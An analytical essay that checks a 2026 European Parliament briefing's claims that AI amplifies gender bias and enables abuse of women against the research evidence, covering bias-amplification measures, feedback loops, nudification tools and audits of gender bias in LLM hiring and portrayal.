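# The European Parliament briefing on AI and gender bias in information: what it claims and what the evidence shows

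## What the briefing says

*Women in an artificially enhanced information space* is a policy briefing on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects women in the information space, which includes the news sites, search engines, social media feeds and chatbots through which people get and share information. Naja Bentzen wrote it for the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2026), the European Parliament's in-house research department. The subtitle, "Countering gendered AI-generated information manipulation", and most of the summary refer to people who use AI to deceive the public or to attack women. But Bentzen also claims that AI itself worsens gender bias, meaning systematic differences, not justified by the facts, in how women and men are portrayed or treated.

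EPRS writes briefings to give Members of the Parliament and their staff background on a subject before they debate it or legislate on it. Members vote on resolutions, which state the Parliament's position if they pass, but they don't vote on briefings. Briefings also don't present new research. For example, an earlier one by the same author, *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), draws on newspapers, think tanks, fact-checkers, EU bodies and academic papers, links to them page by page, and includes no original study. A disclaimer at the end states that the author is solely responsible for the content and that no opinion in it should be taken as an official position of the Parliament. The Parliament's name on an EPRS briefing therefore doesn't make a claim in it any more reliable than the source behind it.

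The web page for the new briefing is labelled "last updated: 29 October 2026", so the text existed by then, though some reports date it to November. The most likely reason is the Parliament's Gender Equality Week (2 to 8 November). The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) *Topical Digest* (2026) on women in power, a reading list for that week, is also dated 29 October. If the briefing came out that day, many of its readers probably first saw it in November. EPRS also tends to date its papers by month alone (Bentzen's earlier PDF has just "December 2025"), which could make such an error easier.

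### Four claims in one paragraph

The opening paragraph of the summary is short and dense, and it runs together four assertions that need quite different evidence.

One claim is that AI "is already amplifying gender bias in the information space". Amplifying a bias means making it larger, not just repeating it. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in only 20% of the photographs of it used to train an image generator. If women appear in 20% of the generated pictures, the generator has repeated the skew in its data, although it still shows fewer women than the occupation has. If they appear in 5%, it has amplified the skew, whether the comparison is with the training data or the occupation itself. Testing the claim therefore requires a baseline as well as a measurement of the output, and the result can depend on which baseline is used. The words "already" and "in the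 information space" also mean that the skew has to appear in products people use now, so a laboratory test of a model nobody uses would not be enough.

The briefing also claims that AI makes abuse of women easier. Bentzen's main example is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning genuine or fabricated sexual or nude images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. To support this claim, an investigator would need to compare the skill, time and money it took to make such an image before and after AI tools arrived, and find out whether the number of images rose as they became easier and cheaper to make, and who appears in them. Who appears in them is probably the easiest to establish, because researchers can look at the images or at the requests that users type. The effect on volume is harder to measure, since abusers hide much of what they make and platforms delete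 some of the rest.

Bentzen also writes that AI enables "behavioural manipulation" and "global influence campaigns". Both appear in a list that includes NCII and ends with the phrase "primarily harming women and children". The phrase more plausibly applies to NCII alone, in which case her claim about campaigns is only that some of them attack women for being women, and that AI helps. If it applies to the whole list, she is asserting that AI-assisted influence campaigns in general harm mainly women and children, which her own earlier work makes hard to believe. The campaigns she described in December 2025 included a fake video of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy ordering his soldiers to surrender, fake audio of an opposition leader before an election in Slovakia, and a false story about the purchase of a French bank. These concerned a war and an election, and did not target women in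 particular.

Even the narrower version takes several steps to establish. Investigators have to show that a campaign exists and who runs it, that the operators used AI, that they targeted women through gender stereotypes or sexual material, and that the attack affected its target or its audience. They often manage the first steps but not the last. Another question is what AI added. In December 2025, Bentzen noted that "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools, were still more common in 2024 elections than deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that falsely appear to show a real person. She thought the share of AI material was growing, but according to some research she cited, human actors "remain the primary drivers".

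The fourth claim is the broadest and the hardest to test. Bentzen writes that negative effects on gender equality are visible "across societies, across policy areas and across the world", and that they often speed up "reversals of previous positive trends". This goes well beyond the information space. Supporting it would require long statistical series in which some measure of equality improved and then declined, with the decline steepening after AI tools spread and other causes failing to explain it. Bentzen herself points to another possible cause when she writes that the pressures on women online "go hand in hand with a global backlash against gender equality". The two may share a cause, or either may drive the other. If the backlash began earlier and for political reasons, AI may have hastened it, or may only have given its supporters a new tool without changing its pace.

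The rest of the summary is more cautious in some places and less exact in others. Bentzen writes that AI-accelerated pressures "can" cause severe harm to individuals and "can" hamper women's democratic participation. Showing that these harms are possible takes far less evidence than showing how often they happen. She also says that women in visible public roles, such as politicians, journalists, experts and human rights defenders, face "higher volumes of sexualised attacks". The comparison could be with men in the same roles, women out of public view, or the past, and each would need different data. In her account, the attacks serve to undermine these women's credibility and deter them from taking part, but this describes the attackers' purpose and leaves open how many women withdraw. The summary closes with the EU's commitment to equality in its Treaties and with its digital rules, which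 Bentzen presents as a framework meant to make the online world safe for everyone.

### From "appears to facilitate" to "is already amplifying"

Eight months earlier, Bentzen had covered much of the same ground in softer terms. She called new digital technologies "a mixed blessing" for women's rights and representation in the European Parliament's *Women in the age of AI-enabled disinformation* (2026), a briefing of 4 March. She wrote that new AI technology, such as software for making deepfakes, "appears to facilitate" growing hostility towards women in the information space, a qualification she dropped in the October briefing.

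The two phrases are about different things, so they don't show that Bentzen had grown surer of a single claim. The March sentence concerns hostility, and its counterpart in October is the clause in which AI is "enabling and facilitating" abuse and manipulation. That clause is firmer than the March sentence because it uses the same verb without "appears to". The sentence about amplified gender bias has no counterpart in the March summary, which doesn't use the word "bias". The October summary is also narrower about benefits. In March Bentzen granted that digital tools often promise to make public debate more inclusive, including for women, whereas the benefits promised in October are productivity and growth.

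Bentzen and the Parliament had both raised the idea that AI worsens bias before. In December 2025 Bentzen wrote that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, "can exhibit and exacerbate" trends and implicit biases already present in its training data. Her example was online political discussion, which makes up a large part of that data and can pass on stereotypes about people or groups. She concluded that generative AI seemed more likely to amplify existing dynamics than to create new ones. The European Parliament's *Women's rights and democracy* (2026), a background paper for a committee meeting on stereotypes, disinformation and violence, followed on 28 February 2026. It stated without qualification that digital technologies, including AI, "have also exacerbated gendered risks", and gave algorithmic bias as the first example. Firm and hedged wordings therefore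 appeared within the same week, and the firm wording of October need not reflect anything that researchers found over the summer.

The European Parliament's *Women in an AI-enhanced infosphere* (2026) is Bentzen's set of slides for a training session on 27 May 2026, between the two briefings. The slides show some of her reasoning but cannot stand in for the October text. On one slide she lists four effects of generative AI. It makes existing challenges worse, and here she names bias in language models and "grooming", which probably means seeding the web with false stories so that chatbots absorb them. It adds precision and scale. It fine-tunes an information environment that already relies on shock. And it drives "dopamine addiction", which she calls a gateway to exploitation. The first two effects continue points she made in December. The last is a different kind of claim, a psychological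 one, and the slide gives no source for it.

The nine entries in the reference list at the end give a better idea of where her evidence comes from. Two are her own earlier briefings. Five concern foreign interference and security: a 2026 threat report and a 2024 investigators' guide from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service; a webinar on how foreign actors exploit pop culture; NATO's policy on women, peace and security; and a framework for analysing gender in hybrid threats from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The other two are an EU publication on democracy and the information space and an article in *Science* on holding internet platforms accountable. Going by the titles, none of them tests whether AI systems portray women and men differently. The two charts on women that she took from outside bodies show the content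 of deepfake videos and the share of women in the AI workforce, and neither measures bias in AI output.

This affects how much we can infer from "already". Bentzen's sources are strongest on hostile actors, where dropping "appears to" seems best supported. For gender bias in AI output, the summary gives no study, figure or date, and her earlier documents offer only a plausible mechanism and an example from politics. Lack of space may explain the missing evidence, but the March text was also a summary and kept the hedge. Evidence on whether AI now amplifies gender bias must therefore come from research outside these documents, above all from audits, in which researchers feed a system inputs that differ in one respect, such as the gender of a name, and compare the outputs.

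### The terms

Bentzen uses the EU's official definition of disinformation, taken from its 2018 action plan. It covers verifiably false or misleading information that someone creates and spreads for economic gain or to deliberately deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. An honest mistake that people pass on in good faith is misinformation instead.

Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the EU's term for deceptive influence activity by foreign states or their proxies. The EEAS definition, which Bentzen reproduces in her slides, describes a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. State or non-state actors can engage in it, including proxies inside the target country. Because the definition emphasises behaviour, a network of fake accounts that spreads a true but embarrassing story about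 a minister could count as FIMI. A domestic politician who lies about the minister would be spreading disinformation, but without any foreign involvement.

Bentzen uses the less familiar term "malign creativity" in the October summary as a heading for behavioural manipulation, global influence campaigns and NCII. The phrase comes from a 2021 report of that name by Nina Jankowicz and colleagues at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, on how abusers use gender, sex and lies against women online. The report used it more narrowly, for the coded language, constantly altered memes and similar tricks that abusers use to evade moderation on social media. Bentzen has stretched it to cover almost any hostile use of AI. The older sense is still useful because it picks out something observable, abuse that changes its form to escape detection, which a state-run influence campaign or a fake nude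 need not involve.

### Falsehood or violence

Gendered disinformation is false or misleading content that uses gender stereotypes or sexual material to discredit or silence women or gender-diverse people. Researchers disagree about whether to classify it as disinformation that exploits gender or as violence that uses falsehoods. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, takes the first view and calls it a form of "identity-based disinformation". The US State Department's *Gendered Disinformation*, which presents an assessment made jointly with the EEAS and four other governments, takes the second. It describes a subset of misogynistic abuse and violence that uses false or misleading narratives, often with some coordination, to keep women out of public life. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups that campaign on internet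 rights, also treats it as one form of gender-based violence carried out through technology.

Gehrke and Amit-Danhi (2025), in *Gendered disinformation as violence*, take the second view furthest. They object that existing definitions overlap with hate speech, harassment and propaganda, which fragments the field. Jankowicz and colleagues, for example, had required "falsity, malign intent, and coordination". Earlier theorists had defined disinformation by deception, potential for harm and intent to harm. Gehrke and Amit-Danhi want to drop intent because, they argue, the potential for harm exists whether or not anyone means it. A man who shares a degrading false story about a woman politician because he finds it funny may not realise that she, or other women who read it, will experience it as violence. They replace the model of a malign actor and a message with a triangle of content and its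 creators, victims, and audiences. Harm flows between all three corners, and people's roles can shift or overlap. A woman who comes across an attack on someone like her, for example, is both audience and victim.

This proposal has merit, because intent is hard to prove and a definition that depends on it leaves out most of the people who spread a story. But Gehrke and Amit-Danhi still define gendered disinformation by its purpose, as something that people employ "to prevent women and gender minorities from further political participation". They allow the manipulation of content to be unconscious, so presumably the purpose belongs to a social system and not to the person who clicks "share". That may be right, but a system's purpose is no easier to establish than a person's. The wider definition also brings back the overlap with harassment and hate speech that they set out to remove.

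Bentzen combines both views. In the October summary, she describes gendered disinformation as "a strategy to silence women and gender-diverse groups" and also as a form of online gender-based violence. A strategy implies intent, so her position is closer to the State Department's than to Gehrke and Amit-Danhi's. Lucina Di Meco of the campaign group #ShePersisted offered a third framing at the May session where Bentzen presented her slides. The session was hosted by the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and academics. According to EDMO (2026), Di Meco used the term "gendered information warfare" for a combination of pushback against women's rights, persistent online violence and information manipulation, and presented attacks on women leaders as a matter of national security as well as of violence.

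The choice of definition determines what a researcher counts. If a former partner posts a genuine nude photograph of a councillor online, the image is clearly NCII, but it is not disinformation in the EU's sense because it is true. A fabricated nude on a website that advertises its pictures as fakes deceives few visitors, but the woman in it still suffers. A fact-checker's tally of false stories will leave out both images, while a survey of women in politics about abuse will pick up both, along with many insults that contain no factual claim and that no fact-checker could rate.

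## How AI could amplify gender bias: the theory

Bentzen's summary for EPRS doesn't explain how AI would amplify gender bias. Computer scientists have studied the question for about a decade, mostly by comparing a system's output with the data it learned from. A system trained on skewed data can repeat, enlarge, reduce or even reverse the skew.

### Measuring amplification

The usual measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied systems that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. For each activity they calculated a bias score:

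bias score for women = pictures of the activity with a woman ÷ pictures of it with a woman or a man

They did this once for the training data and once for the labels that the trained system gave to new photographs. Amplification is the difference:

amplification = bias score in the output − bias score in the training data

For each activity, they used the score for the gender with more than half of the training pictures, then averaged the scores over all activities. A positive score means the system increased the skew, zero means it reproduced the skew, and a negative score means it reduced it. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the output, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average over 212 activities was 5 points, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

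This measure can give misleading results. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reanalysed the 2017 study's predictions on a second set of photographs, which had about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the formula counts ovens as skewed towards men. But men made up a larger share of the photographs overall, so ovens were actually associated with women. When the system strengthened that association, the formula recorded a 10-point fall in bias. The system also identified men in 75.6% of the pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off for choosing "man" so that the totals matched, average amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1, which means almost all of it had come from the cut-off setting.

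For image generators, measured amplification depends on which training pictures researchers compare the output with. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion on 62 occupations and at first found an average amplification of 12.6 points. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics contained a gender word, against 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts never mentioned gender. When the comparison used only training pictures whose captions had no gender words and resembled the prompts, amplification fell to 4.4 points. The lower figure is a better measure of what the model itself adds, but the higher one is arguably more relevant to what people see, because someone who types "engineer" still gets fewer women than the training pictures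 of engineers contain.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures of engineers, 700 of men and 300 of women, and a user asks a model trained on it for "an engineer". A model that always gives its most likely answer draws a man every time, so the share of men rises from 70% to 100%, an amplification of 30 percentage points. A model that samples in proportion to its data draws men 70% of the time, so amplification is zero.

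A system that has to guess is right most often if it always chooses the most likely answer. If it must label the gender of engineers whose faces it can't see, always answering "man" is right 70% of the time. Answering "man" for a random 70% of them and "woman" for the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training that rewards correct answers therefore also rewards amplification wherever the evidence is weak. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who could be either nurses or doctors. If the data contain twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate system labels all of these women nurses.

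Now suppose the collection grows by 1,000 new pictures each round, and the developer retrains the model on all of it. The table shows the share of men in the collection. In the first two cases, the model makes all the new pictures. In the last case, people contribute half, and 70% of the pictures they contribute still show men.

| | Most likely answer | Proportional sampling | Most likely answer, half of new pictures from people |
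|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Round 1 | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Round 2 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Round 3 | 92.5% | 70% | 81.3% |

Proportional sampling keeps the share of men steady on average, though chance will move it slightly each round. If people supply half of the new pictures, that share never exceeds 85%.

Many real models fall somewhere between these two rules. Suppose a model moderately prefers the likelier answer by squaring the odds, so that 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9 and men make up 84% of its output. If a developer trains a second model of the same kind on that output alone, and a third on the second's, men make up 97% of the second model's output and 99.9% of the third's.

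### Routes to a larger skew

A model trained on skewed data only repeats the skew, unless the data are already more skewed than the world they depict or something else enlarges the skew.

One possible cause of amplification is a preference for likely answers. Language models usually choose at random among possible words, weighted by probability, which should protect them from this. But after initial training, developers train them further on people's ratings of their answers, and this tends to narrow what they produce. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and Holtzman in which the number of plausible next steps in a text fell from about 12 to about 1.2 in models with such training. Part of the reason may be that raters like the familiar. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they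 favour answers the model was already likely to give before this training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. The same paper notes that narrowing isn't guaranteed, and that some models give answers more varied than the data they should match.

Image generators have a different control with a similar effect, called guidance, which sets how closely a picture follows the prompt. The generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. If its unprompted pictures lean towards women, exaggerating the difference pushes the result towards men. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports that guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 enlarged the majority gender in 75.0% of comparisons for mostly male occupations and 70.8% for mostly female ones. It also enlarged male majorities by more than female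 ones. When the researchers shifted the unprompted prediction towards men, this gap in amplification shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3, which supports their explanation that the lean in unprompted predictions causes it.

A social media feed can enlarge a skew without generating any content. Platforms commonly rank posts by how likely they predict users are to click, comment or share. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a platform predicts clicks from 5.0% of users for a man's post and 4.8% for a comparable post by a woman. If there is room for only one, the platform always shows the man's post, so a difference of 0.2 points in predicted clicks becomes a difference of 100 points in exposure. The platform then collects click data only on the posts it showed, so it gathers little evidence that could correct the prediction. Taori and Hashimoto cite research on recommendation systems in which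 ranking for accuracy alone crowded out minority groups, who then stopped using the platform. Ranking by engagement does not inherently favour men, however. It would favour women's posts if they attracted slightly more clicks, and it would spread posts attacking women if those did.

Training new models on AI-generated content could pass on gender bias from older models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was highest on the least connected sites (27.5%) and lowest on the most central ones (11.6%), so a developer's choice of sites affects how much AI text a new model learns from.

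Taori and Hashimoto worked out how far this process can go. If a newly trained model is more biased than its data by at most d, then

total amplification ≤ d × (m + k) ÷ m

where m is the number of examples that people add in each round and k the number that models add. If models supply half of the new examples, the limit is 2d, and if they supply 80%, it is 5d. At 24% it would be only about 1.3d, although Visokay and colleagues counted all existing pages, and the share among new ones is presumably higher. The result depends on people continuing to supply examples with the original skew, and on d not growing as the data grow.

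In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, an image classifier predicted each label about as often as it appeared in the training data, and the skew hardly changed. Another experiment used the photographs of activities from the 2017 study. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, this rose to 95% or 97%, depending on how many of the new labels came from the model. Most of the amplification therefore happened before any feedback. Predictions for mostly male activities shifted further towards men at the same time, so an average across all activities could have hidden both changes.

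Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar experiment with text in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They repeatedly trained a small language model on professional biographies that it had written wholly or in part, and measured the gap between how well it recognised women's and men's occupations. When each new biography opened with a passage from a real one, which made up nearly half of the text on average, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. By then, the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to about 25%, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the narrower gap is weak evidence that the model had become fairer. The model had half a billion parameters (adjustable internal values), far fewer than leading commercial models,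 and Proskurina and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

Seo and Chung's report on the labour market, *When AI Met Gender*, describes the loop between biased data and AI as a "self-reinforcing vicious cycle". The bias can also appear to level off, depending on how it is measured. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) fed a model's output back to it as new prompts for three rounds, without retraining it. On a measure based on similarity of meaning, a low initial bias grew by 36% and a high one shrank by 26%, as if both were moving towards a level set by the model. But a simpler count of stereotyped pairings, such as "she" with "nurse", rose by 71% when the initial bias was low and barely changed when it was high.

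People can also pass on a skew from AI. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for great engineers, gets a list of men and writes a blog post about them. A developer who filters out AI-generated text will keep the post, because a person wrote it. Experiments suggest that people absorb bias from AI. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also cites studies in which essays and stories written with AI help became more alike, though these studies didn't concern gender. If many people pass on AI's skew, Taori and Hashimoto's limit would no longer hold, because people would stop supplying examples with the original skew.

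### Training that pushes the other way

Developers can also use the later training that narrows a model's answers to try to make them fairer, by rewarding balanced answers or adding examples that break a stereotype. Kattamuri and colleagues paired prompts with gender-swapped versions, such as "male nurse" and "female engineer", and trained a simple classifier on the resulting text. The classifier's bias score was 91% lower on average than without the swaps, but only 32% lower where the initial bias was highest.

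A correction can overshoot. In the invented example, the odds that the model draws a woman are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 7/3 makes them even. Multiplying them by 5 makes them 15 to 7, so women appear in 68% of the pictures. The same fivefold correction gives 83% women for an occupation that was already balanced. Some audits of AI in hiring have found a skew in favour of women, which an overshoot could produce, though so could other causes.

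Narrowing can also turn a correction into the opposite bias, because a preference for likely answers enlarges any majority, including one that developers created while correcting another. If a correction brings women to 51% and the model then always gives its most likely answer, every engineer it draws will be a woman.

### Why cheaper production matters for abuse

Even without any of this, AI might increase the abuse of women by making it easier. Someone who wants to make a fake nude weighs the satisfaction or money it would bring against the skill, time, expense and risk of punishment. When these obstacles shrink, more people find it worthwhile, even if nobody's motives have changed. Suppose 1,000 people in a city want a fake nude of someone they know, and 10 of them can make one with editing software. An app that needs only a photograph raises the number of possible attackers from 10 to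 1,000. It also widens the choice of victims to people such as classmates, because it takes a minute to make an image that once took days and was mostly worth making only of someone famous.

Nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, can harm women most even when the underlying model is unbiased, because users choose the victims. Some of the apps are themselves biased. EDMO reports that many don't work on pictures of men, and that links advertising nudification apps on mainstream social platforms rose by more than 2,400% in two years.

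In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found web pages for 22 Members of the European Parliament that link to a nudification tool next to the member's biography or portrait. An attacker may now need little effort to make a fake sexual image of these members. The researchers found manipulated sexual images online for only eight members, so easy access to a tool does not prove that anyone has used it.

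Removing abusive images hasn't become easier at the same rate as making them. A victim has to find and report each copy, while according to EDMO, people copy the images and search engines index them faster than anyone can track them down. In theory, making the images easier to produce leads to more abuse unless something else, such as a greater risk of punishment, offsets this. The theory can't predict how much more, because nobody knows how many people had the motive and lacked only the means.

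### What theory cannot settle

It is uncertain whether an AI model will exaggerate or reduce the gender bias in its data. If 70% of the engineers in the data are men, the model's output could show 100% men, 70%, 50% or 32%, depending on choices that developers rarely publish and can change with any update. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the output of image generators with labour statistics. Gen-4 exaggerated the gender skew in US occupations by about 44%, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it.

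Bentzen's claim also concerns the information space as a whole, so the net effect depends on how many people use each product and what they ask it for. A popular chatbot that reduces a skew could outweigh several little-used image generators that increase it. A feed could then undo the chatbot's effect by ranking the balanced articles it writes below skewed ones. Even if the net effect were zero, some people could still be treated unfairly, since a system that favours men for one job and women for another can look balanced on average.

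## Tests of what AI systems produce

Some audits check how AI systems portray women and men when asked to write about or draw a person. Others check whether the systems judge identical files, such as job applications, differently under a man's name and a woman's. The results differ so much that someone could use them to argue that AI is biased against women, in their favour, or hardly at all.

### Younger women, older men

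In the largest study of portrayal, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined age in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They took all 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English, and collected the top 100 Google images for each. They hired 6,392 people to judge the faces from Google and Wikipedia. Three people assigned each face a gender and one of seven age groups. Women looked younger than men on both sites, by 0.37 of an age group on Google and 0.71 on Wikipedia.

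Make-up and filters can make a woman look younger than she is, so the researchers also used pictures of celebrities whose real ages are public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

According to the US census, working women are not younger than working men, so a real age difference doesn't explain these results. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, but they had no census figures that gave both age and gender for individual occupations, so they compared whole industries. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. The age gap in the images was wider for occupations with higher status and pay, although these correlations were weak (about 0.1).

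This is good evidence of bias online, but not of bias in AI output. The Google pictures date from August 2020, before AI image generators were widely used. The search engine's ranking may have contributed to the bias, but the survey can't separate its effect from the skew in the pictures available. The survey mainly shows the kind of material that AI systems learn from. The researchers also found the same association in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the categories most associated with men were also most associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

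Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations, giving it only the occupation and a name. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and generated 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the researchers let the model choose the applicant's name and gender, the men were again older, by 1.3 years.

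The model's age gap of 1.6 years is an amplification compared with the workforce, where the census shows no gap, but it may not be one compared with the training data. The gap among celebrities online is much larger, though celebrities are hardly typical of what the model learned from.

The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. This difference is small, adding up to just over one point over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. The model had written these résumés itself and given the men longer careers, so the scores don't show how it would treat a man and a woman with the same record.

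In Stanford's news article about the study, *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault calls AI companies' filters for stereotyped material "a simplistic approach" that can miss a bias combining gender and age. The résumé test supports him, because a résumé for a 34-year-old woman contains nothing that a filter could flag, and the bias shows up only in the average of thousands of résumés.

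### Identical job applications

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a method that economists use to detect discrimination by employers. They took about 6,000 entry-level job adverts from large US companies and invented pairs of applicants for each, a man and a woman with the same age, education and work history. Only the name differed. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs. The gender gap, in percentage points, is

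gap = (share of men who get a "yes" − share of women who get a "yes") × 100

A positive gap means that the model favours men. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The difference, 923, is 1.92% of all pairs, so the gap is 1.92 percentage points.

The table shows eight of the 13 models.

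| Model | Release | Gap (points) | Pairs where only the man got a "yes" | Pairs where only the woman did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +1.92 | 1,750 | 827 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −5.80 | 1,137 | 3,926 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −1.85 | 597 | 1,484 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −0.84 | 3,097 | 3,503 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.03 | 1,873 | 1,886 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −2.12 | 1,991 | 3,008 |
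| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | +0.11 | 1,738 | 1,684 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.18 | 499 | 586 |

Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. The smallest of the ten gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, which is sizeable relative to its overall acceptance rate. It accepted only a quarter of applicants, about 28% of the women and 22% of the men.

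Applicants can lose interviews because of their names even when the gap between men and women is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to two equally qualified people in 3,422 pairs, about 7% of the total, but it rejected men and women almost equally often.

Models also favour women when scoring Japanese résumés, even though women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 12 men's and 12 women's names on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They asked five models, in Japanese, to score each candidate from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, and also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was statistically significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

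Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender did not significantly reduce the preference. Deleting the names removed nearly all of it, but this result was almost guaranteed because the names were the only difference between the women's files and the men's. Real résumés can also reveal gender in other ways, such as through a women's college or a sports team, so deleting names might reduce the preference less in practice. Deleting the names also led GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the files without them.

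An audit that asks only one question can miss a bias in the opposite direction from the one it finds. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models three questions about each of 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they rated women as more qualified. But most of them, though not GPT-4 or Gemini, offered women less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall and was largest, at 11 cents, in Mistral's offers to consultants. The paper appeared in April 2026 but is based on a 2024 thesis, and some of the models it tested, such as Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0, are now well out of date.

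### How both findings can hold

A model asked to write a résumé from only a name and an occupation must invent an age and a career, and it can draw only on the associations it has learned, including the one between women and youth. When it judges a finished application, the age and career are already there, so the name adds little information, and any steps the developer took to discourage discrimination may have more influence on the answer.

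GPT-4o mini shows both patterns. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced in the résumé test, and it favoured them by 1.85 points in the test by Gao and colleagues. (Guilbeault and colleagues date the résumé test to June 2024, a month before the model's release date in the table, so either the date or the model name is probably wrong.) The results agree where the two studies overlap. Gao and colleagues used entry-level jobs, for which most applicants are probably young, and young women also scored above young men in the résumé test. Because Gao and colleagues tested only entry-level jobs, they could not have found an advantage for older men in senior ones.

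Both patterns could affect the same woman. If she asks a chatbot to draft her résumé and gives it few details, it may invent a shorter work history for her than it would for a man. If the employer then screens applications with a similar model, she may have a small advantage over a man with an identical résumé, but hers may already be weaker than the one the chatbot would have written for a man.

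Models also differ by generation, but the evidence that they switched cleanly from favouring men to favouring women is weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. But they tested only one model from 2023, and other researchers got different results from models of that period. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite JobFair, a 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 favoured women in every industry tested. Gerszberg and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, was up to three times as likely to hire women under one version of their prompt. The wording of the prompt may therefore matter as much as the year of the model. The gaps do seem to be shrinking, as all four 2026 models that Gao and colleagues tested had gaps below 0.7 points.

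These tests also differ from how employers would use AI. Many of the models are small or cheap, such as "mini", "flash" and "Haiku". Gao and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newest OpenAI model and required a one-word answer about one candidate at a time. An employer might let a model reason at length, compare a hundred applicants and write a summary of the best ten. These differences could change the results in either direction. In the study by Gerszberg and colleagues, asking models for reasons made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone but did not consistently reduce the gender gap.

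### Stories and scripts

Tests of stories, scripts and pictures are closer to Bentzen's subject than tests of hiring decisions, because people publish such material and others see it. An employer's private decision about an applicant isn't really part of the information space.

The best-known early test of this kind is UNESCO's *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), which covered GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. One of these models described women in domestic roles about four times as often as it did men. People still quote the figure, although developers replaced these models long ago.

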